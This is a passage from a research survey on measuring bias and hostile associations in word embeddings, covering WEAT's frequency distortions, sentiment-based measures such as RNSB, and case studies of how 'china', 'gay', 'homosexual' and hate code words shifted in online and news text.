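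The two columns are not on the same scale. In the experiments with people, the effect size and p-value describe variation between participants. An embedding has no participants, so the same statistics describe variation between words, and Caliskan-Islam and colleagues warn that the two sets of statistics have entirely different meanings.

The result for first names also held when *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) repeated the test with much larger word lists from a psychological dictionary. The European American names again had more pleasant associations. The paper found no clear difference between men's and women's names.

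### How word frequency and word choice distort WEAT

Cosine similarity divides by the lengths of the vectors, and in word2vec and GloVe a vector's length depends on how common the word is. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that this can create an association where there is none. For example, a country name might have a dot product of 2 with both *gift* and *filth*, so by their definition it is no more associated with one than the other. If the vectors for the name and *gift* have length 5 and the vector for *filth* has length 4, the cosines are 0.08 for *gift* and 0.10 for *filth*. Subtracting the second from the first gives the name a score of −0.02, only because *filth* has a shorter vector.

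A neutral word scores zero only if the attribute words on the two sides are equally frequent. Pairs such as *man* and *woman* are fairly close in frequency in most collections, but pleasant and unpleasant words may not be. Valentini and colleagues showed that this problem also arises in practice. In their experiment with shuffled text, common words still leaned towards *he*.

The choice of attribute words can matter just as much. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that *door* was more strongly associated with the male word than *curtain* was when the attribute words were *masculine* and *feminine*, but more strongly associated with the female word when they were *man* and *woman*. Both results had the maximum effect size of 2 and a p-value of 0.

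Those extreme values follow from using one word per list. With only two targets, the standard deviation is always half the difference between their scores, so the effect size is always 2 or −2. *Dog* and *cat* got an effect size of 2 from a difference of 0.001. The p-value is no more informative, since two words can be arranged in only two ways and a positive difference is always larger than its reverse. The test of flowers and insects had 25 words in each list, and lists of that length are harder to manipulate. But a comparison of two or three countries with two or three others would be close to the *door* and *curtain* case. *Bias Silhouette Analysis* (2021) states more generally that it is unclear how well the fixed word lists behind WEAT and similar measures reveal bias.

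Letting software choose the words makes it much harder to pick them to suit a conclusion. In *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019) grouped first names by the similarity of their vectors, grouped 30,000 common words by topic, and searched each topic for the words most strongly tied to each group of names. For one group of names in word2vec, the program returned *illegal immigrant*, *drug trafficking* and *deported*. To check that such links were not accidental, they rotated the word vectors at random relative to the name vectors 10,000 times and counted how often an equally strong link appeared. This test does not rule out the effect of word frequency. A random rotation also destroys any alignment between rare names and rare words, so a link due to rarity alone could pass.

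Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) showed how misleading frequency can be in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, which used 1.12 billion tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas. They trained word2vec on a mixed sample from all the areas, continued the training separately on 500,000 tweets from each area, and ran WEAT on each resulting model with the African American and European American names. Areas with higher anti-Black WEAT scores also had higher average scores on the Implicit Association Test. The correlation was 0.23, and 0.22 after they controlled for poverty, education, population and region.

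Once they controlled for how often Black names appeared in an area's tweets compared with White names, the figure fell to 0.06 and was no longer statistically significant. The WEAT score had mostly reflected how rarely people in some areas mention Black names. Van Loon and colleagues explain that people use positive words more often than negative ones, and embeddings tend to place words of similar frequency near each other, so a rare name ends up closer to negative words regardless of what is written about people with that name.

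One warning sign was that WEAT scores were *lower* where White residents expressed more racial resentment. Name frequency explains some outcomes better than others. For residential segregation, the coefficient was −0.12 both with the ordinary controls and with name frequency, but it was significant only with the ordinary controls. The study also compares areas, so it does not prove that the 1.41 for first names in GloVe is spurious. But it is a good reason to distrust a WEAT score that makes a seldom-mentioned country look more disliked than France.

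Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed replacing WEAT with a measure that does not divide by the lengths of the attribute words' vectors. For a pair of words $x$ and $y$, such as *man* and *woman*, it is the dot product of the word's vector with the direction from one to the other:

$$\beta(w)=w\cdot\frac{x-y}{|x-y|}$$

Ethayarajh and colleagues call this measure the relational inner product association, and they used it for their finding about *nurse*. Its value changes little if *king* and *queen* replace *man* and *woman*, provided the two pairs differ in the same way. Hostility has no equally obvious set of word pairs. Slurs and their neutral counterparts might work, but the researchers tested only gender.

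### Similarity to swear words

Elsafoury, Wilson and colleagues (2022), in *SOS*, measured offensive associations more directly. They started with 279 single-word swear words and a list of identity terms. For each set of embeddings they averaged the vectors of the swear words into one vector $\bar o$ and computed its cosine with each identity term $w$. They then rescaled the results so that the lowest identity term gets 0 and the highest gets 1:

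$$\mathrm{score}(w)=\frac{\cos(w,\bar o)-\min}{\max-\min}$$

The table gives the average scores for four groups of identity terms in 15 sets of static embeddings. FastText is a later method related to word2vec, and its "subword" versions also learn from pieces of words.

| Embeddings | Women | LGBTQ people | Non-white ethnicities | White ethnicities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec, Google News | 0.293 | 0.475 | 0.456 | 0.390 |
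| GloVe, Wikipedia and news | 0.435 | 0.669 | 0.234 | 0.169 |
| GloVe, Twitter | 0.679 | 0.454 | 0.464 | 0.398 |
| Urban Dictionary | 0.509 | 0.582 | 0.282 | 0.244 |
| 4chan and 8chan | 0.880 | 0.616 | 0.326 | 0.176 |
| GloVe, web (42 billion words) | 0.567 | 0.480 | 0.446 | 0.291 |
| GloVe, web (840 billion words) | 0.318 | 0.472 | 0.548 | 0.278 |
| fastText, web | 0.284 | 0.503 | 0.494 | 0.311 |
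| fastText, web, subword | 0.473 | 0.445 | 0.531 | 0.379 |
| fastText, Wikipedia and news | 0.528 | 0.555 | 0.393 | 0.265 |
| fastText, Wikipedia and news, subword | 0.684 | 0.656 | 0.555 | 0.579 |
| SSWE, sentiment-based, Twitter | 0.619 | 0.438 | 0.688 | 0.560 |
| word2vec with gender bias reduced | 0.205 | 0.446 | 0.471 | 0.420 |
| GloVe (Wikipedia) with gender bias reduced, P-DeSIP | 0.266 | 0.615 | 0.354 | 0.314 |
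| GloVe (Wikipedia) with gender bias reduced, U-DeSIP | 0.266 | 0.616 | 0.343 | 0.299 |

In 14 of the 15 sets, terms for non-white ethnicities were closer to swear words than terms for white ones were. The non-white list includes the nationalities *Mexican* and *Indian*, and the white list includes nine nationalities, among them *Norwegian*, *Canadian* and *German*. The published averages combine these with the other terms. The lists also include *black* and *white*, whose static vectors mix the ethnic sense with the colour. With a different list of 427 swear words, marginalised groups as a whole still scored higher in 11 sets.

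The rescaling makes comparisons between rows unreliable. Suppose three identity terms have cosines of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.14 with the swear words in one set of embeddings, and 0.10, 0.40 and 0.70 in another. Both sets get scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, although the association is far stronger in the second. Similarly, the Wikipedia-based GloVe's score of 0.669 for LGBTQ terms only means that these terms are fairly high in the range of identity terms in that set. Elsafoury and colleagues were surprised that this was the highest score for LGBTQ terms, above even that of the embeddings from 4chan, but it doesn't mean that Wikipedia links the terms to swearing more strongly than 4chan does.

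A similar doubt applies to their finding that reducing gender bias made the vectors worse for non-white ethnicities. The GloVe score rose from 0.234 to 0.354 or 0.343. But if the correction moved the highest- or lowest-scoring identity term, every other score would change, including those of ethnic groups whose vectors had barely moved relative to the swear words.

Elsafoury and colleagues compared the scores with a survey of how many people in each group had experienced hate online. In the American sample, the shares were 60% for ethnicity, 61% for LGBTQ people and 44% for women, so each correlation is based on only three points. Calculated from the published figures, the correlation is above 0.99 for word2vec and about −0.8 for the 4chan embeddings. *Darkness can not drive out darkness*, an earlier version of the work by Elsafoury, also used a different American survey, which reversed the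 pattern. Scores from the Twitter, Urban Dictionary and 4chan embeddings agreed well with that survey, while those from word2vec and the Wikipedia GloVe did not. Because each correlation uses so few points and the results depend on the survey chosen, these comparisons can't establish that the measure tracks real hostility.

The measure has only one attribute list, so it avoids WEAT's problem of unequal word frequencies between two lists. The frequency of the identity terms still matters, since rare terms may lie closer to rare swear words. Sexual swear words also complicate the results, because a high score for women may partly come from pornographic text.

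### A sentiment classifier that preferred Italian food

Cosines do not show what software would do with the vectors. In 2017 Robyn Speer, who worked on the knowledge database ConceptNet, trained a classifier and published the code and results as a tutorial, *How to make a racist AI without really trying*. Speer deliberately chose the most ordinary option at each step.

Speer trained a logistic classifier to predict from a word's GloVe vector whether the word was positive or negative. The vectors came from 42 billion words of web text, and the training examples were 90% of a well-known sentiment lexicon of positive and negative words. The classifier was right 95% of the time on the remaining 10%. Each word's score was the logarithm of the predicted odds that it was positive, and a sentence's score was the average over its words.

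The classifier gave sensible results for sentences that expressed an opinion. "This example is pretty cool" scored 3.89, and "meh, this example sucks" scored −1.18. Then Speer tried sentences that differed in a single neutral word:

| Sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| Let's go get Italian food | 2.04 |
| Let's go get Chinese food | 1.41 |
| Let's go get Mexican food | 0.39 |
| My name is Emily | 2.23 |
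| My name is Heather | 1.40 |
| My name is Yvette | 0.98 |
| My name is Shaniqua | −0.47 |

The classifier had learned which directions in the vectors separate positive words like *easygoing* from negative words like *bellicose*. The vector for *Mexican* lay further towards the negative side than that for *Italian*, although nobody had labelled *Mexican* as negative. Speer had noticed the same pattern earlier in restaurant reviews, where Mexican restaurants got lower sentiment scores for no good reason.

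Averaging a sentence's word scores shrinks the difference between *Italian* and *Mexican*. Speer's program splits the food sentence into six pieces, because it counts the *s* in *let's* separately. A gap of 1.65 between the two sentences therefore means a gap of about ten between the two words, roughly the distance between *undecided*, at −2.8, and *world-famous*, at 6.9.

The classifier had been trained only on positive and negative words, which might have forced it to call every word one or the other. Speer tried adding 800 neutral words to the training examples, with a strong weight on predicting them to be neutral, and reported that the results changed little.

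To go beyond single examples, Speer scored 153 first names typical of white, Black, Hispanic and Arab or Muslim people. The F-statistic compares the variation between the groups with the variation within them, so a higher value means a larger ethnic difference:

| Embeddings | Accuracy on sentiment words | F-statistic for names |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, web | 95.0% | 13.0 |
| word2vec, Google News | 94.3% | 15.6 |
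| ConceptNet Numberbatch | 97.5% | 3.8 |

Even with GloVe, a name's group accounted for only about 21% of the variation between names. ConceptNet Numberbatch, Speer's own set of embeddings, combines several sources and includes a step to reduce prejudice. Its builders were already using these name lists to check for bias, so its good result is not an independent test.

Van Loon and colleagues' objection applies to the names, since *Shaniqua* is much rarer than *Emily*. It applies less to the food sentences, because *Italian*, *Chinese* and *Mexican* are all common words. But those three sentences are only an illustration, and comparing nationalities requires a way to summarise many sentences.

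### Relative Negative Sentiment Bias

Sweeney and Najafian, in *A Transparent Framework for Evaluating Unintended Demographic Bias in Word Embeddings*, turned much the same procedure into a measure for any number of groups. They trained a logistic classifier on the vectors of the same lexicon's words and had it predict, for each national identity term, the probability $f_i$ that the term is negative. They then divided each probability by the sum of them all, to get its share $P_i$, and measured how far the shares are from equal. With $t$ terms, the Relative Negative Sentiment Bias (RNSB) is

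$$\mathrm{RNSB}=\sum_{i=1}^{t}P_i\ln\frac{P_i}{1/t}$$

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actual shares and equal ones. It is 0 if the classifier treats all the terms alike.

Suppose the predicted probabilities for three nationalities are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. They already add up to 1, so they are also the shares, and an equal share would be 1/3:

$$2\times0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{1/3}+0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{1/3}\approx-0.204+0.353\approx0.15$$

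With three nationalities the highest possible value is ln 3, about 1.10, when one of them has all the predicted negativity.

The published scores were:

| Identity terms | GloVe | word2vec | ConceptNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| National origin | 0.6225 | 0.1945 | 0.0102 |
| Religion | 0.3692 | 0.1026 | 0.0291 |

GloVe would have the same score, 0.6225, if 54% of the national terms shared all the negativity equally and the other 46% had none. The equivalent share is 82% for word2vec and 99% for ConceptNet. In the GloVe results, Sweeney and Najafian singled out *Indian*, *Mexican* and *Russian* as terms that software built on the embeddings might treat unfairly in similar ways.

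RNSB does not measure the overall level of negativity. Probabilities of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.06 also give 0.15, although the classifier gives all three terms a low probability of being negative. Three probabilities of 0.9 give 0, the best possible score. The score also doesn't show which nationality has the highest probability, so it should always be reported with the individual probabilities. Its possible range grows with the number of terms, which makes the scores for nationality and religion hard to compare.

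The classifier's settings can affect the score too. Speer's classifier gave many words log-odds near 9 or −9, which correspond to probabilities very close to 1 or 0. A classifier trained with a stronger penalty on large weights would give less extreme probabilities, and usually a lower RNSB, from the same vectors. Sweeney and Najafian published one score per embedding with no margin of error, so small differences between embeddings are not very reliable.

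The large difference between ConceptNet and the other two embeddings, word2vec and GloVe, is more convincing because Speer found it with first names and Sweeney and Najafian found it with national and religious terms. The two studies disagree about whether word2vec or GloVe is more biased. Speer found a larger ethnic difference in word2vec, whereas Sweeney and Najafian found that RNSB for national origin is more than three times as high in GloVe. Both results may be right because the studies used different words, but GloVe is not always more biased than word2vec.

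### Measures that work for nationalities

For nationalities, the measure that best withstands the objection about frequency does not use embeddings at all. Valentini and colleagues compared a word's PMI with two lists of context words, which reduces to a ratio of two shares:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(x,A)-\mathrm{PMI}(x,B)=\ln\frac{P(x\mid A)}{P(x\mid B)}$$

In the earlier invented collection, the country name appeared in 40 of the slur's 2,000 pairs, or 2%. If it appears in 10 of the 10,000 pairs that contain a set of friendly words, or 0.1%, the ratio is 20 and the score is about 3.0. The friendly words are five times as common as the slur, but this does not skew the score because each share is relative to its own list. The measure captures only direct co-occurrence, so it misses a name that is used in similar contexts to a slur but never appears beside one. It is also noisy for rare names, and it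 requires the training text, which the makers of embeddings often do not publish.

When only the vectors are available, a sentiment classifier is more useful than WEAT. The classifier is trained on a whole lexicon, which leaves researchers less room to choose words that favor a particular result, and it can rank any number of countries. But it measures valence rather than hostility, and it may still have learned that rare words tend to be negative.

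Another approach is to test whole sentences. In *On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings*, Dev, Li and colleagues (2019) trained a model to classify whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They gave it about 2.1 million pairs such as "The evil person crashed a car" and "The French person crashed a car", using 32 nationalities and 26 words of praise or blame. Neither sentence in a pair implies or contradicts the other, but with GloVe vectors the model misclassified about a quarter of the pairs. It assigned a 97% probability that a sentence about an *unprofessional* person implied the same sentence about a *Ukrainian* person, and a 95% probability that a sentence about an *evil* person contradicted the same sentence about a *Canadian* person.

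This avoids the problems of cosine similarity and shows that a nationality can change a program's output. Some of the errors may come from the inference model, but the vectors probably cause at least some of them, because Dev and colleagues found fewer errors after removing a nationality-related direction from GloVe. The overall figure combines hostile errors with flattering ones, such as inferring that a *great* person is a *Qatari* person. Measuring hostility would require a separate count, for each country, of the errors that involve words of blame.

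WEAT can be used for nationalities only if the word lists are long and their words are about equally common. The swear-word measure can rank names within one set of embeddings if the names are similarly common. A low score on any of these measures does not show that a name is free of hostile associations. *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings* (2024) cites work in which WEAT missed some kinds of bias. Whether a high score predicts a hate-speech classifier's mistakes is a separate question.

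Shuffling the text, as Valentini and colleagues did for gender, would be a good check on any of the embedding measures. Sweeney and Najafian did not do this for their national-origin scores, so it is unclear how much of GloVe's 0.6225 comes from what people wrote about the countries and how much comes from how often people mentioned them.

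## Names of countries and groups in hostile online text

During COVID-19, researchers could study how hostile writing affects a country's name by following the word *china* as the writing around it changed. In *Go eat a bat, Chang!*, Tahmasbi, Schild and colleagues (2020) gathered 222 million English tweets and 16.8 million posts from /pol/, the "Politically Incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan. The posts run from 28 October 2019, about two months before the first reports of the virus, to 22 March 2020. The researchers trained a separate skip-gram word2vec model on each week's posts from each site.

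These were the nearest neighbours of *china* on /pol/ in the first and last weeks, with their cosine similarities:

| Rank | Week to 3 November 2019 | Week to 22 March 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | japan, 0.779 | ccp (Chinese Communist Party), 0.738 |
| 2 | singapore, 0.737 | chinese, 0.730 |
| 3 | chinese, 0.733 | chinas, 0.711 |
| 4 | ccp, 0.730 | a slur for Chinese people (plural), 0.694 |
| 5 | taiwan, 0.711 | the same slur (singular), 0.662 |
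| 6 | russia, 0.708 | a name for China built on that slur, 0.651 |
| 7 | india, 0.703 | whistleblowers, 0.641 |
| 8 | venezuela, 0.697 | chernobyl, 0.635 |
| 9 | surpass, 0.691 | childkiller, 0.634 |
| 10 | korea, 0.670 | embargo, 0.626 |
| 20 | the same slur (plural), 0.644 | engrish (mocks Asian-accented English), 0.606 |

The plural slur climbed from twentieth place to fourth, but its cosine similarity rose by only 0.05. The scores of the other countries fell much more. *Japan* dropped from 0.779 in November to below 0.606 in March, which was the lowest score on the list. So the slur rose largely because the countries above it had dropped off the list. In November, people on /pol/ wrote about China much as they wrote about other countries, but in March they no longer did.

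The word *chinese* was already close to slurs before the pandemic. In the November model, the plural form of one slur was its fourth-nearest neighbour and the singular was its eighth, with a similarity of 0.622. By March the singular was second, at 0.730.

### Twitter and the longer record

On Twitter, the neighbours of *china* in November were words about politics and trade, such as *xinjiang*, *tibet* and *tradewar*. In March they were about the virus and who was to blame for it: *wuhanvirus* (0.758), *chinavirus* (0.739), *boycottchina* (0.705) and a shortened form of *culpable* (0.722). Only one of the eight slurs on Tahmasbi and colleagues' list reached the top twenty, a blend of *China* and *Nazi* that ranked eighteenth.

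A top-twenty list can miss changes among lower-ranked words. The cosine similarity between *chinese* and the slur most common on /pol/ rose on both sites over the five months, and rose more on Twitter, even though the slur is absent from Twitter's top-twenty lists for the first and last weeks.

Shen, He and colleagues (2022), in *On Xing Tian and the Perseverance of Anti-China Sentiment Online*, followed the same words from mid-2016 to March 2021, in 206 million posts from /pol/ and 8.1 billion from Reddit. Three people worked on both studies and the /pol/ data overlap, so this is a continuation more than an independent replication. The researchers trained a model for each month and mapped the neighbours of *china* for seven of those months. On /pol/ the word was near *taiwan* and *asia* in late 2016, near the two Koreas in August 2017 and near Hong Kong in October 2019. Slurs appeared among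 its neighbours in January 2020, together with *quarantine* and *outbreak*. The slurs were still there in March, but by January 2021 the word had moved part of the way back towards its earlier neighbours.

On Reddit, *china* also moved from place names towards words about the pandemic, but Shen and colleagues found no slurs among its closest neighbours. Reddit banned hate speech in June 2020, so the ban cannot explain why the slurs were absent in January and March.

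A rise in the use of slurs relative to the ordinary word helps explain the vectors on /pol/. For every 100 posts with *chinese*, the board had about 30 with the singular slur before the pandemic and about 42 during it. More writers were using a slur where others used the ordinary word, which strengthens the second-order association between the two.

The hostility on /pol/ therefore lasted for at least a year, though it weakened somewhat at the end. The data stop in March 2021, so they can't show whether other countries' names later returned to the words nearest *china*. Some country names do reappear when the years are pooled. In the model that Shen and colleagues trained on all the /pol/ posts, *taiwan*, *india*, *japan* and *russia* were among the twelve words nearest *china*, although a mocking misspelling of *China* ranked second.

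Shen and colleagues also compared each month's vector for a word with its vector in a model trained on Google News. For *china* on /pol/, the average cosine similarity fell from 0.25 before the pandemic to 0.18 during it. The figure for *hk* (Hong Kong), one of the comparison words they describe as more stable, fell almost as much, from 0.28 to 0.22. Any change of subject can affect this measure, hostile or not, so the neighbour lists are better evidence of hostility.

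### Noise, one busy poster and the writer's intent

Neighbour lists vary even when the text stays the same. *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings* (2018) defines a word's stability as the share of its ten nearest neighbours that two sets of embeddings have in common, and compares word2vec models that differ only in their random starting values. By this measure, the stability of *china* on /pol/ between the first week and the last was 20%, since only *chinese* and *ccp* appear in both lists. Judging how much of the change is noise would require the same figure for two models of a single week, or for two quiet weeks.

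The amount of text also affects how reliable embeddings are, as *Predicting Embedding Reliability in Low-Resource Settings Using Corpus Similarity Measures* (2022) notes. An average week had only about 800,000 posts on /pol/, compared with more than ten million tweets. Word frequency could also have distorted the results, as it did the WEAT scores for first names. The share of /pol/ posts that mention *china* more than doubled during the pandemic, and this increase alone could have moved the word's vector away from that of *japan*.

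Noise is unlikely to explain the whole change, because the rise lasted, appeared on both sites, and began when news of the virus did. The cosine between *chinese* and *virus* was below 0.5 on both sites in the early models. After the week that ended on 19 January 2020 it was mostly above 0.5, and in the last week it passed 0.6.

Single entries are less reliable. *Childkiller* was the ninth-nearest neighbour of *china* because one very active poster kept repeating a sentence that accused China of making the virus as a weapon. In the follow-up study, the word also comes first among the typical words for a topic about the Chinese government. That topic's share of toxic /pol/ posts about China grew from 4.8% to 5.9%. Shen and colleagues take this as a sign of growing anger at the government, but if the same poster was still active, some of that anger came from one person.

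The lists also don't show why people wrote what they did. In March 2020, the third-nearest neighbour of *chinese* on Twitter was *scapegoa*, a clipped form of *scapegoat* or *scapegoating*, and a hashtag calling Donald Trump a racist was in the same region of the map. People who objected to the abuse also helped shape the vector for *chinese*.

Researchers can easily mistake a name that attracts hostility for a hostile term. In *A longitudinal sentiment analysis of Sinophobia during COVID-19 using large language models*, Wang and Chandra (2024) selected "Sinophobic" tweets using keywords that included slurs but also the bare words *China*, *Chinese* and *Wuhan*. These keywords would select a tweet that the paper prints as an example of text cleaning, which criticises the Australian prime minister for joining war games with China during a pandemic, although its author wanted less conflict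 with China. Trends in tweets selected this way partly reflect how people talk about China in general.

Automatic toxicity scores can have a similar fault. Shen and colleagues used Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, and found that 54% of /pol/ posts with *china* or *chinese* scored at least 0.5 for attacks on identity, compared with 37% of other posts. The posts with these words may contain more such attacks, but some of the gap may also come from the classifier's reaction to the names.

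### "Queer" in formal and informal text

The difference between /pol/ and Reddit suggests that the choice of training text decides much of what a name's vector looks like. Elsafoury, Wilson and Ramzan (2022), in *A Comparative Study on Word Embeddings in Social NLP Tasks*, give a compact example, the five nearest neighbours of *queer* in five published sets of embeddings:

| Embeddings | Nearest neighbours of *queer* |
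|---|---|
| word2vec, Google News | genderqueer, LGBTQ, gay, LGBT, lesbian |
| GloVe, Wikipedia | transgender, lesbian, lgbt, lgbtq, bisexual |
| GloVe, Twitter | feminist, gay, two forms of a slur for gay men, a vulgar insult |
| Urban Dictionary | homosexual, four derogatory words for gay men |
| 4chan and 8chan | metrosexual, transvestite, three derogatory words for gay men |

The sets of embeddings differ in training method as well as in text, as Elsafoury and colleagues acknowledge. The two GloVe rows are the fairest comparison because they share a training method, and they show a clear contrast. The swear-word scores for LGBTQ terms pointed the other way, but those scores are not comparable between sets.

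*Queer* is a hard case because it has been used as an insult and many people now use it as a name for themselves. Insults among its neighbours on Twitter could come from people who use it as an insult, people who discuss such insults, or both. Hostile neighbours are not always a defect. Elsafoury and colleagues found that embeddings trained on social media worked better as input to a cyberbullying detector than those trained on formal text, presumably because formal text contains too few insults to learn from.

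### "Gay" and "homosexual" in the *New York Times*

Linguists call it pejoration when a word's meaning gets worse. Mendelsohn, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky (2020), in *A framework for the computational linguistic analysis of dehumanization*, found an example in the *New York Times* between 1986 and 2015, and took more precautions against noise than the COVID-19 studies. They started each year's word2vec model from vectors trained on all thirty years, averaged the results of ten models, and looked at a word's 500 nearest neighbours. They then averaged the valence of those neighbours, using a lexicon that scores 20,000 words from 0 (unpleasant) to 1 (pleasant).

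The neighbours of *gay* became more pleasant over the period. Those of *homosexual* were less pleasant from the start and became slightly worse. Some of the ten nearest words show how the two terms parted:

| | *gay* | *homosexual* |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | homophobia, feminist, suffrage, sexism | premarital, promiscuity, intercourse, consenting |
| 2000 | interracial, homophobia, ordination, discrimination | deviant, promiscuity, immoral, criminalizing |
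| 2015 | couples, marriage, equality, closeted | adultery, infanticide, fornication, abhorrent |

*Gay* and *homosexual* can refer to the same people, so a change in who was in the news doesn't explain the gap between them. The newspaper's style rules explain some of it. By 2013 the *Times* allowed *homosexual* only for sexual activity or clinical orientation and in quotations and paraphrases. In 2014 the word appeared in 208 paragraphs, compared with 3,669 for *gay*. As editors switched to *gay* for ordinary uses, statements by people who disapproved made up a larger share of the remaining uses of *homosexual*.

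The difference also affects readers. Mendelsohn and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment in which people asked about "homosexual rights" were less supportive than people asked about "gay and lesbian rights". Most of the effect came from respondents with strongly authoritarian attitudes. The vectors for *homosexual* therefore reflected a real connotation of the word.

The nearest neighbours of *gay* were misleading in two years. In 1999 they were less pleasant than in almost any other year, and *homicidal*, *imprisoned* and *hatred* appeared among them only in that year. The cause was coverage of Matthew Shepard, a gay student murdered in Wyoming in October 1998. Their pleasantness next dropped markedly in 2014, when the newspaper reported on anti-gay laws and violence in Uganda and Russia. In both years *gay* referred to the victims. Mendelsohn and colleagues think that such repeated associations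 could still harm how people see the group, but that would be an effect of the news rather than a change in the word's meaning.

Pleasant neighbours can mislead just as easily. The neighbours of *homosexual* were unusually pleasant in 1993, with words such as *pledge*, *readiness* and *inclusion*, because the newspaper was covering the dispute over whether gay people could serve in the American military.

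### Words coloured by their company

Semantic prosody is the colouring that a neutral word takes on from the words people usually put beside it. It is a middle case between a changed meaning and a run of bad news. Hauser and Schwarz (2023) give the example of *cause*. People rate the word 5.13 on a scale from 1 (very unpleasant) to 9 (very pleasant), which is almost exactly neutral, yet the words that most often follow it include *problems*, *death*, *damage* and *cancer*.

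A word's usual neighbors affect how readers interpret it. In one of Hauser and Schwarz's experiments, 405 people read that a substance either "causes" or "produces" endocrination, an invented medical condition. Of those who read "causes", 72.9% thought endocrination was bad, compared with 48.5% of those who read "produces". An embedding that puts *cause* near misfortunes captures an association that people respond to but seldom report when asked. In a rough count, Hauser and Schwarz found 307 words in a list of 13,772 whose usual neighbors were clearly more pleasant or unpleasant than the word's own rating.

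Whether group names work the same way is less certain. Hauser and Schwarz cite a study of *Black*, which often appears with *discrimination*, and *African American*, which often appears with *equality*. People concerned with discrimination gave more money to organisations with *Black* in their names, and people concerned with equality gave more to those with *African American*. But Wang and Chandra cite two studies from the pandemic, each with about 500 participants from the United States, Canada and India, that found no evidence that the terms "Wuhan virus" and "China virus" increased hostility to Chinese people. People already know a lot about China and may have firm opinions of it, so a few nearby words probably change their view of it less than they change their view of an invented disease.

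A word's prosody also depends on what a person has read. Hauser and Schwarz suspect that scientists associate *cause* less with misfortune because they use it in more neutral contexts. By the same reasoning, *china* could sound hostile to regular readers of /pol/ but not to people who mostly see it in trade news. A static embedding trained on both kinds of text gives the word a single vector for both audiences.

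### Ordinary words as code

Sometimes people deliberately give a neutral word a second, hostile meaning. In 2016 some racist Twitter users began replacing the names of groups with the names of internet companies to evade moderation software. They used *Google* for Black people, *Skype* for Jewish people and *Bing* for Chinese people. In *Detecting the Hate Code on Social Media*, Magu, Joshi and Luo (2017) labelled 1,999 tweets containing such words, 1,048 of them as hateful. They then trained a classifier on which common words each tweet contained.

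The classifier was right 79.4% of the time. It flagged 873 of the hateful tweets (83%) and 236 of the 951 harmless ones (about 25%). These rates would not be good enough for ordinary traffic, where nearly everyone who writes *Skype* means the company. If one tweet in 100 used the code, the classifier would flag about 83 hateful tweets and about 2,460 harmless ones out of every 10,000.

Taylor, Peignon and Chen (2017), in *Surfacing contextual hate speech words within social media*, looked for code words without a list to start from. They trained two kinds of embedding. One used a window of nearby words, which tends to group words by topic. The other used grammatical relations, such as which verb a noun is the subject of, and it groups words that can fill the same slot in a sentence. They compared ordinary tweets with text from a network of users around two white supremacist websites. For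 *skypes*, the four nearest words were:

| Text | By topic | By grammatical role |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tweets | skyped, facetime, skype-ing, phone | whatsapp, line, snapchat, imessage |
| Extremist network | chat, dropbox, a slur for Jewish people, line | cockroaches, an outdated term for Black people, facebook, animals |

In the extremist text, "skype" still mostly resembles software terms in topic, but its grammatical role has shifted from that of an app to that of a living thing, because the writers say that skypes should leave the country or that someone should expel them. This change of category is strong evidence that the word has a second meaning.

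The same method is much weaker for nationalities. *Chinese* and a slur for Chinese people refer to the same people, so they can appear in many of the same contexts even if the meaning of *Chinese* never changes. Shen and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that *china* was shifting from the name of a country towards slurs. Their vectors show only that people on /pol/ used *china* and the slurs in increasingly similar sentences.

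### Telling an insult from a target

The cases so far suggest that a reader can test whether a word is itself insulting, without using embeddings, by putting it into a plain question such as "Is your new neighbour ___?" If the question is insulting, the word made it so. *Slurs and Negation* (2016) reports an experiment in which slurs remained offensive in questions and conditionals, were less offensive in reports of what someone else had said, and were hardly offensive at all in negated sentences. A test sentence such as "He is not a ___" would therefore miss slurs.

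One can then replace the word with a neutral description, such as "the country" or "people from China", in hostile sentences that contain it. If the sentence is as hostile as before, the hostility is in the rest of it and the word only names the target. For example, one /pol/ post in the data called for a nuclear attack on China, and it is just as hostile with "that country" in place of the name.

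| Word | Insulting in a plain question? | Hostile sentences after the replacement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slur for Chinese people | Yes | Milder, or no longer hostile | Insult |
| *China* on /pol/ | No | As hostile as before | Target |
| *Gay* in the *Times*, 1999 | No | The report of violence stays the same | Target |
| *Homosexual* in the *Times*, 2015 | To some readers | Often somewhat milder | Partly pejorative |
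| *Skypes* as code | No, merely odd | "The apps" makes nonsense, "Jewish people" makes sense | Code |

These results are judgements about typical sentences, and a real study would need several readers and a random sample for each word. Taylor and colleagues give some reason to expect readers would agree with each other. They had about fifty people rate posts containing code words, without explaining the code. For posts from the extremist network, agreement was 0.871 on a scale where 1 is perfect, although there were only five posts for each word.

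A philosophical objection to the replacement step is that replacing a slur may change whom the sentence is about as well as its tone. Foster argues in *Busting the Ghost of Neutral Counterparts* that a slur and its supposed neutral equivalent are related like "chick flick" and "romantic comedy", which overlap without covering exactly the same films. The objection matters less for *China*, because the replacement only spells out what the name already means.

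A rougher method, for people with too much text to read, is to compare the word's neighbours across sources. A word that has become an insult should have hostile neighbours wherever people use it, while a word for a frequent target should have ordinary neighbours where few writers are hostile. *China* fits the pattern of a target, since it had no slurs among its closest neighbours on Reddit even in March 2020. Evidence from /pol/ also suggests this. Tahmasbi and colleagues found 50 new terms there that were close to *chinese*, including some insults, and people would have had little need for new insults if the ordinary name had become one.

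Grammar can help separate victims from objects of contempt. Mendelsohn and colleagues used a lexicon of 900 verbs that estimates how a writer feels about each verb's subject and object. For *attack*, it scores the attacker at −0.6 and the victim at 0.23, so a report that someone attacked a gay man would not count against *gay*, whereas it does in a neighbour list. However, the method misreads negation and needs sentences of a simple form, of which the researchers had only 39 for *homosexual* in 2015.

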